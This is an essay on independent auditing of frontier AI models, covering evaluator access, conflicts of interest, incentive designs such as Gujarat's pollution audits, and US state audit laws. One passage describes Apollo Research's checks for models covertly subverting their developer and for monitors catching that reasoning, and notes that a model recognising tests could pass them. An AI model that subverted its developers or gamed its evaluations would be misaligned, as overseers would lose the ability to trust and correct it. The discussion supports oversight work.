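The levels mostly measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, and reaching a higher one doesn't remove the limits of the tests. At level 4, an auditor could be nearly certain that a developer had hidden nothing and still not know how its model will behave in a language nobody tested. Brundage and colleagues say that even at level 3, the best available alignment techniques could have weaknesses unknown to both the auditor and the developer.

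### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Adoption is voluntary, and evaluators who adopt it answer questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, helped write the standard. It asks developers for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. It keeps some test questions to itself so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on questions that may have leaked. It gives developers only summary scores, because a company that knew which questions its model had failed could train it on those.

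In its AEF-1 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to NPR. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

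As a rough calculation of what the missing days could mean, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some serious fault, and that each day of testing has an independent 5 percent chance of finding it. If the fault exists, four days of testing would find it 19 percent of the time and twenty days 64 percent. A clean result would lower the probability of the fault from 20 percent to about 17 percent after four days, or about 8 percent after twenty. In real testing the daily chance varies, because testers spend the first days setting up and find the easiest faults early. But the disclosure lets a reader tell a four-day search from a twenty-day one, which isn't possible from "SecureBio tested the model" alone.

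Disclosure doesn't give an evaluator more time, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." An evaluator who turns down four days of access may get none, and the developer can probably find another evaluator or release the model without the test.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is also too weak on conflicts of interest. AEF-1's employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to consult for it or have a job offer pending. An evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No checklist can stop an evaluator from worrying that the developer will deny it access to the next model after a harsh report.

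The gaps in the employment check look fixable, for example by asking about the past two years and about current job offers. A strict ban on industry ties would be harder to apply, because few people with the skills have no such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

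### What an auditor learns from the inside

More access changes the questions an auditor can answer. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says that an evaluator's access shapes the entire method. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access to the model, limited information and short deadlines can make evaluations less rigorous. Wider access lowers the risk of missing a danger or raising a false alarm, but it exposes the developer's secrets to more people.

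The work of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, shows why an auditor may need to see inside. In November 2026 Apollo agreed to put a team of six in OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. **Training did not reward subversion** (working covertly against the developer). Apollo needs the training data, snapshots of the model from different stages of training and records of what OpenAI changed along the way.
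2. **Strong tests do not bring out subversion.** Chatting with the finished model provides some evidence here, though a model that recognizes the tests could pass them.
3. **Models have not attempted subversion inside the company.** This calls for OpenAI's own monitoring records.
4. **Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion.** Apollo has to examine the monitoring as well as the model.

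An outsider with ordinary access could test only part of this. That is a strong reason to give auditors access to training records and model internals, since a model could pass every outside test even if its training had rewarded it for cheating. But auditors with better access may still be unable to interpret what they find. In AuditBench, tools for examining a model's internals worked less well than varied prompts.

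Incidents raise the same problem of access. METR's approach to investigating them calls for reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. After the Hugging Face attack, the investigators had only six days on site. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

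Private interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. That month OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If he is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the firings.

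When auditors see private evidence, readers have to take some of it on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic risk report that relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff use the models. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public can't see, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

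### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that, according to Anthropic, they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to staff. They could catch problems that appear months before anyone offers a model for testing.

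Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on it (Anthropic, 2025). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, holds that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture plainly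 fails.

Anthropic's argument for Accenture is that the firm knows how businesses use AI. This is an advantage, because many evaluators know little about where people will use a model, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture could advise Anthropic on business customers while another organization did the auditing.

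Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which it announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators more independence. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

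These terms go beyond level 1, but auditors at level 3 could examine any system and would need far more people. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of procedure behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His comparison is fair, so if METR says nothing about some part of Anthropic, the reason could be that nobody had time to look there.

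Anthropic gives METR better terms than its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio's own rules forbid developers to redact results to hide bad news, but Anthropic could still hide them by withholding approval. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after its current review.

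On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. OpenAI can't ask Apollo for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For instance, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log to publish this. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions.

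thezvi welcomes the four choices but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and there are limits on whom they can talk to. METR's first project covers a single training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR proposed. And none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That last gap seems the most serious, given how OpenAI handled the alert before the Hugging Face attack.

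### Scholl's argument from credit ratings

Even a well-placed auditor may have reasons to go easy on the company. Scholl bases his case against licensed verifiers on the credit rating agencies, which gave the safest rating, AAA, to packages of risky home loans before the financial crisis of 2008. His argument has four premises:

1. **The company under review chooses and pays the reviewer.** Banks paid the agencies to rate their loan packages. In the schemes of Fathom and of Hadfield and Clark, a developer likewise picks its verifier.
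2. **A strict reviewer loses business.** If someone at an agency thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor.
3. **Punishment for leniency is late and light.** Penalties reached the agencies about a decade later and never threatened their survival. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. Arthur Andersen is a counterexample, since its customers abandoned it after Enron, but Scholl says governments have since chosen not to kill off large accounting firms, because so few are left.
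4. **Customers won't insist on strictness.** People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, because they don't want it to burn down. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because much of the harm would fall on others.

If all four hold, verifiers will enforce the minimum that the government defines and compete on speed and price.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Gillian Hadfield trust licensing to keep verifiers strict. A verifier that loses its license loses all its customers, so it could lose more money by being lenient than it gains. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator fine developers, a power that Scholl notes is missing from Fathom's plan. Competition pushes licensed verifiers to find cheaper and better tests. On this view, the realistic alternative is that developers keep assessing themselves, and they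 have an even stronger interest in a good result than verifiers do.

Licensing works only if the government can tell when a verifier is lenient. It can do this for common harms, such as car crashes, but rare catastrophes are harder. Suppose that careless verification leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster each year and careful verification leaves 0.1 percent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be about 90 percent under a careless verifier and about 99 percent under a careful one, so the government could hardly tell them apart by their records. Government certification did not make the credit rating agencies strict.

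The case for outside auditors is stronger when the alternative is self-assessment, because even a lenient auditor may notice something that the developer's staff missed. But if a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, a careless auditor could leave the public worse off than self-assessment would, because the developer would have one less reason to be careful.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

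An experiment in India tested what happens when the company under review no longer chooses and pays the auditor. In the state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants must hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

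1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average,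 with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence for Scholl's first two premises, in a market where auditors could easily have told the truth. It also shows that a government can fix much of the problem without abolishing private audits. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all at once. Random assignment and central payment might have done much less if nobody had rechecked the readings.

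That rechecking makes the result hard to apply to AI. An engineer can remeasure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and expect a similar reading, but AI evaluators have no standard instrument. Two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model, as ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra showed. If a second team disagreed with an AI auditor, the regulator might not know whether the auditor had been lenient or had only used a different method.

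The Gujarat auditors also knew the true readings, or could easily have found them, and the reform gave them a reason to report them. An honest AI auditor may still not know whether a model would help an attacker who had six months to work. Better incentives could lead the auditor to say so more plainly and to search harder, but they can't produce a measurement that nobody knows how to make.

Regulators could still recheck some parts of an AI audit. If the auditor files the model version, the scaffold and the settings, a second team can rerun a random sample of the tests. Regulators could also test how well an auditor finds faults by planting some in models. Suppose a regulator gives each auditor 20 models, each with one planted fault, and requires it to find at least 16 of the faults. An auditor that catches 90 percent of such faults would pass about 96 percent of the time, and one that catches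 half would pass less than 1 percent of the time. This test would distinguish the two auditors much better than a ten-year record without a catastrophe.

The verifiers would have to be unable to tell these models from the ones they ordinarily check, and that may be hard to arrange. The Gujarat auditors audited many plants and didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat. But there are only a few frontier models, and a verifier will know when a developer is about to release one. A regulator might also need the developer's help to plant a fault in a copy of the real model.

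### Who pays, who chooses and who bears the loss

Koivula and Tlaie point out that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on a single AI company. The assessors' staff may also hold shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Pooled funding, random assignment and mandatory insurance each address a different part of this problem.

With pooled funding, developers or governments pay into a common fund, which then pays the auditors. A company therefore can't withhold an auditor's payment over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues require payment from a source other than the audited company at level 3 and above.

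A fund that paid METR's costs indefinitely would not remove its ties to AI companies. METR already takes no funding from these companies or their executives, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. But it discloses that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. It also shares a research center with some AI company staff, and some of its evaluators have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned METR's independence from Anthropic for reasons like these.

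Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, so a strict auditor doesn't lose its next job to a lenient one. Scholl objects that this also removes the competition that is supposed to improve the science. A simple lottery would remove it, but a regulator could give more of the work to auditors that caught more planted faults, so that they compete on how well they find faults.

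A shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle. Freedman told NPR that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide, most of them specialized. If only three could test for help with biological weapons, and one had ties to the developer, only two would be left for the lottery. Developers may also resist admitting an auditor they don't know, who could soon be working for a rival. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR, citing the risk of leaks to other companies. Auditors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and using separate teams for different companies.

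Mandatory insurance puts the inspector's own money at risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association, which grew into the inspection company TÜV, had to pay for explosions, so it had a good reason to find cracks. An insurer that covered AI developers would likewise want to know the true risk before setting a price, and a lenient inspection would cost it money.

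Insurance should work best for moderate and fairly frequent losses, such as those from an agent that deletes a customer's files, because insurers can learn from claims, as they did with boilers. In a catastrophe, the insurer would bear too little of the loss to have enough reason to prevent it. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $100 million a year. If the policy pays no more than $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is at most $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurers would also have almost no past catastrophes to base prices on. Some have already asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies.

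For commercial products, insurance therefore looks most promising of the three, because it rewards accurate inspection without requiring a regulator to measure accuracy. For catastrophic risks, the arrangement tested in Gujarat is a better model, as long as it includes a way to recheck the auditors' work.

None of the three gives an auditor more days or more documents. An auditor who was randomly assigned and paid from a pool could still get only four business days. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be. Brundage and colleagues suggest a rule from financial auditing that auditors could adopt sooner. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company (an "adverse inference"). A developer that wanted a clean report would then have to open its records or explain why it couldn't.

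## What audit laws ask an auditor to conclude

A law can give auditors more time and access, as Kokotajlo wants, but it also has to specify the question they should answer. Suppose a developer's published safety plan promises that two outside teams will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and that the company won't release a model that crosses a certain danger threshold. An auditor could reach any of three conclusions about this developer:

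1. **It followed its own plan.** Two teams tested each model, and the company released none that crossed the threshold. Contracts, test records and interviews with staff can establish this.
2. **It met an outside standard for managing risk.** The standard might require 20 days of testing on a version of the model without safety filters. The auditor again works mostly from records, but someone has to have written the standard.
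3. **The risk from its model is acceptable in use.** The model won't give dangerous help too often, whoever uses it and with whatever tools.

Only the third conclusion requires the whole inference from passing tests to being safe, with all six of its premises. For the first two, the auditor mainly needs honest records and enough access to read them. A standard could be good enough that any developer that meets it is probably safe, but then whoever writes the standard has to justify that inference.

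### Illinois and the developer's own plan

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

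The developer sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities in its plan, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether they are low enough. The plan also covers only catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that told thousands of patients to take the wrong dose of a medicine would fall outside this definition.

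A finding of this kind concerns what the company did over a year, so it doesn't lapse when the company updates its model, which is a practical advantage. For the same reason, it provides little evidence of how the updated model will behave.

The third conclusion comes up in one part of the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer has called its risk "low," the auditor may have to consider whether that was misleading. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor can find that the developer complied without agreeing that the risk is low.

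Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, though the developer may make them read on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit provision does not protect a developer with a clean report from lawsuits. According to a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft, violations of the Act carry civil penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the first penalty is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

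### What California removed from SB 813

An earlier version of California's SB 813, from June 2026, would have required much more of auditors. A new state commission would have set two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceed it. The commission would also have set the criteria for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs). One criterion was whether an IVO could verify that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The IVO would have had to consider the system's purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affects, and how severe and likely the harms are.

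This is the third conclusion in nearly its broadest form. "Has achieved" already requires evidence about every foreseeable use. "Will maintain" adds a forecast, which could prove wrong if the developer updates the model, a customer gives it new tools or someone posts a jailbreak online. A careful IVO could have supported such a statement for a narrow product like the shop's assistant, as long as somebody kept monitoring it, but no IVO could have done so for a general chatbot with present methods.

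The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 does not contain that wording. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. The law defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in identifying the metrics and methods behind that assessment. An IVO must therefore be competent to assess risk, but the law doesn't require it to find the risk acceptable. It also sets no acceptable level of risk and no period for which an assessment stays valid.

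The law also drops the commission. Instead, the existing Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set application requirements, criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on January 1. There may therefore be no approved IVOs to hire in the law's first year.

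The legal effect of an audit shrank as well. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects summaries of the successive versions. Suppose an AI model injures someone, who then sues the developer:

- **In the first AI version, from spring 2025,** the developer could use a private body's certificate as an affirmative defense, and would win if the model had been certified at the time of the injury.
- **In a later version that spring,** the certificate created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still win, but would have to show that it hadn't.
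- **In the enacted law,** the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court decides how much it matters.

The early versions, from 2025, required private bodies to present plans that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from every model they certified. A legal benefit therefore depended on a conclusion that testers could rarely support. The enacted rule suits the evidence much better, because a court can ask what the auditor tested and whether the injury happened under similar conditions. For instance, an audit of a chatbot's English answers would carry little weight in a case about an agent that deleted a customer's files.

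A Senate committee held the bill in May 2025, and an Assembly committee set it aside on August 5, 2026, before approving an amended version eight days later. The Senate voted 31 to 7 for the January 2026 version and 39 to 0 for the final one (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). The final version was narrower and evidently easier to support, although worries about AI had also grown in the meantime.

### California's registry of auditors

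The companion law, Chapter 178, deals mainly with compliance. From 2029, it bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state (text reproduced in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It can therefore support the first or second conclusion, depending on what the state law in question requires, but it does not assess whether a model is safe.

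An earlier draft of SB 813 defined such audits more broadly, as checks on whether a system meets state law's minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The later version covers internal controls instead, so the auditor examines how the company manages the system and doesn't have to measure the system's performance.

AB 1405 usefully requires the auditor's report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. SecureBio, for example, would have had to mention its missing day with GPT-6 Astra if its assessment had been a covered audit. But the auditor gives the report to the company under audit, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A hospital that wants to buy the system might see only the company's announcement that it passed. Licensed accountants can also meet the reporting requirements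 by following their own professional standards, provided the report addresses the same subject matter.

Neither California law requires developers to undergo audits. According to CIO Dive, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects the two laws to be a first step toward more required audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called California's laws a step in the right direction.

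### Connecticut, Congress and the European Union

Accounts of Connecticut's pilot differ on what its verifiers will check. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analyzed an earlier version of Senate Bill 5, under which the consumer protection department could approve up to five organizations to help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Fathom announced that the pilot had passed in a different bill, House Bill 5222, and that verifiers would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state. The legislature's analysis describes a compliance check, while the assessment Fathom describes could involve anything from applying a process standard to judging risk, depending on the standards the state writes.

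Fathom says that taking part in the pilot is voluntary, but *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from the Connecticut business association CBIA, still lists it as a source of uncertainty for developers. A pilot is a sensible way to find out which conclusions verifiers can support. The earlier version of Senate Bill 5 required a policy institute to evaluate the program and make recommendations.

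Proposals in Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act, go further than the state laws. Another is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to the California committee's analysis, it would require each large frontier developer to retain an IVO twice a year, both to verify that the developer complied with the Act and to assess whether its safety plan, governance and risk controls were adequate. A federal center would license the IVOs and refer problems to the Attorney General.

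Adding "adequate" to the Illinois question matters because a developer could no longer pass by following a weak plan. But to call a plan adequate, an IVO has to judge how much risk would remain if the developer followed it. That judgment raises most of the same difficulties as the third conclusion, unless the federal center says which tests and safeguards are enough. A federal audit could also replace the Illinois one, because Illinois law lets developers follow designated federal rules instead if those rules require equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports.

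The American measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What the auditor examines | Which systems or risks | Timing | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, including its own plan | Catastrophic risks from large developers' frontier models | Every year from 2028 | Developers must be audited |
| California AB 1405 | Internal controls needed for compliance with state law | Any AI system covered by a relevant state law | Registration required from 2029 | Auditors must register |
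| California SB 813 | Risks, by methods the IVO identifies | Any AI system | Criteria for IVOs due by 2028 | Voluntary; an audit is relevant evidence in court |
| Connecticut pilot | Compliance with state law, or state safety standards | AI products | Temporary program | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Compliance, and whether the safety plan is adequate | Large developers' frontier models | Twice a year | Developers must be audited; problems go to the Attorney General |

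Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, the developer draws the third conclusion, rather than an outside auditor. Companies that sign the code agree to define how much systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) is acceptable, and to decide whether each such model stays within that limit. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified one. The evaluators contribute evidence but don't have to endorse the company's decision. This arrangement fits what outside testers can show, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the company, which has the most to gain from releasing the model.

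### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

Someone also has to write the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it, mainly because of its proposed seven-member commission. People use AI in hospitals, banks, power grids, schools and laboratories, and a useful safety standard for any of these requires detailed knowledge of the field. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts in specialized committees, often over many years. The Chamber wrote that "no seven individuals" could be expected to have the necessary expertise in all of these fields.

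The Chamber represents companies that might have to meet the standards, but the evidence supports its argument. In Singapore's pilot, testers had to build new test sets for most of the products. A standard for a bank's billing assistant would be of little use to someone testing a tool that reads X-rays. The number of settings also grows much faster than any commission's staff could.

The objection is weaker for standards about how to run an audit. A requirement that auditors disclose how many days they had, which version they tested and whether its filters were on makes sense in every sector. Seven people could write that requirement and leave medical questions to doctors. The Assembly committee's analysis similarly suggested that working groups develop individual standards and make recommendations to the commission.

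Lawmakers went further and dropped the commission. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. This addresses the complaint about the seven members but doesn't supply the missing standards. The law's liability clause refers to audits under "a standard identified under this chapter," but the agency's main task is to set criteria for approving auditors. If the working groups identify only standards for how auditors should behave, a court will know that the auditor was careful but not how safe the system had to be.

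TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that Ohio, Connecticut and California were developing separate verification schemes and that developers could face conflicting definitions of best practice. The enacted law partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing ones and to accept equivalent audits where practicable.

### Whether standards improve with use

Supporters of these laws can concede that the standards are immature and still argue for starting now. California lawmakers repeatedly considered audit requirements and then removed them, including from early versions of laws on frontier models and companion chatbots. In a letter about AB 1405, business groups called the system for auditing AI "virtually non-existent." But auditors have little reason to invest in better methods if nobody has to hire them, and lawmakers are reluctant to require audits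 while the methods are poor. A voluntary framework could address both problems, because it gives auditors some customers and lets regulators see what goes wrong while the stakes are lower.

Anthropic made a similar case in 2024, writing that it wasn't obvious which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to find out was to build a prototype testing regime and "generate evidence about it." In June, Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary parts of a durable framework.

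The history of car crash tests supports this view, but those tests improved largely because researchers could compare the results with real crashes. If nobody checks audit reports against later failures, issuing more of them may make them more uniform without making them more accurate.

SB 813 requires each IVO to send the state a yearly report that summarizes its standards and methods and describes changes in its governance and funding. The IVO doesn't have to report which systems it assessed, what it found or whether those systems later caused harm. The January 2026 version of the bill would have required IVOs to report whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate for observed and potential risks, and the summer versions would have let the commission run pilots to see how well its standards worked. Neither provision was in the bill that passed.

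The state's working groups could ask IVOs to record a forecast with each assessment, such as no more than one leak of customer data per 1,000 answers, and the conditions under which it applies. A year later, the IVO would report how often the system had leaked data. After a hundred such forecasts, regulators would know whether IVOs that claim 95 percent confidence are right about 95 percent of the time. This would work for common failures but not for catastrophes, because regulators should not wait for enough catastrophes to check the forecasts.

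### Tests as permission or as a guide to repairs

People also disagree about what should happen after a test. Dario Amodei argued in June 2026 that frontier models should have to be tested and audited, as airplanes are, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. On this view, a developer needs permission to release a model and gets it partly through testing.

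The opposing view is that developers should use tests to find what to fix, and that nobody should treat a pass as permission to release a model. A failed test gives specific information, such as which request got past a filter, and a developer can act on it without knowing whether the test covered every use. A pass is much less informative. If it also allows a release worth billions of dollars, the developer has a strong reason to train the model to pass those particular tests, and the auditor will feel pressure to stop looking for problems once the model passes.

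A test can be useful for blocking releases and still be poor evidence of safety. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous fault, and an audit catches such faults at AuditBench's best rate, 58 percent, with no false alarms. If the government blocks every model that fails, it will stop about 12 of the 20 dangerous models. But if every model that passed were certified as safe, about 8 of the 88 or so certificates would be wrong.

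The two views can therefore be combined. A government can block models that fail without declaring that those that pass are safe, and it can keep developers fully liable for harm after a pass. The harder problem is political, because once an agency has allowed a release, its officials will be reluctant to say that they don't know whether the model is safe, and the public will probably assume that they know.

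The enacted state laws tend to focus on fixing problems. Illinois has auditors explain any material deviations they find and allows them to recommend improvements. In California, AB 1405 requires the auditor to describe reasonable remedies for each deficiency where appropriate, and SB 813 explicitly does not make an audit a condition of releasing or operating a system. Under this approach, however, a company can read the recommendations and continue without acting on them. OpenAI's staff did much the same with the June alert before the Hugging Face attack.

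Under another proposal Anthropic made in June, an independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report, rather than issue a certificate or only list repairs. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models. The review would cover whether the report's information was adequate, whether its reasoning was rigorous and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially the overall level of risk. METR already does something like this for Anthropic's reports. An evaluator can write such a review honestly even when the evidence is weak, because it can answer "we can't tell whether this risk is low", which a pass-or-fail form wouldn't allow.
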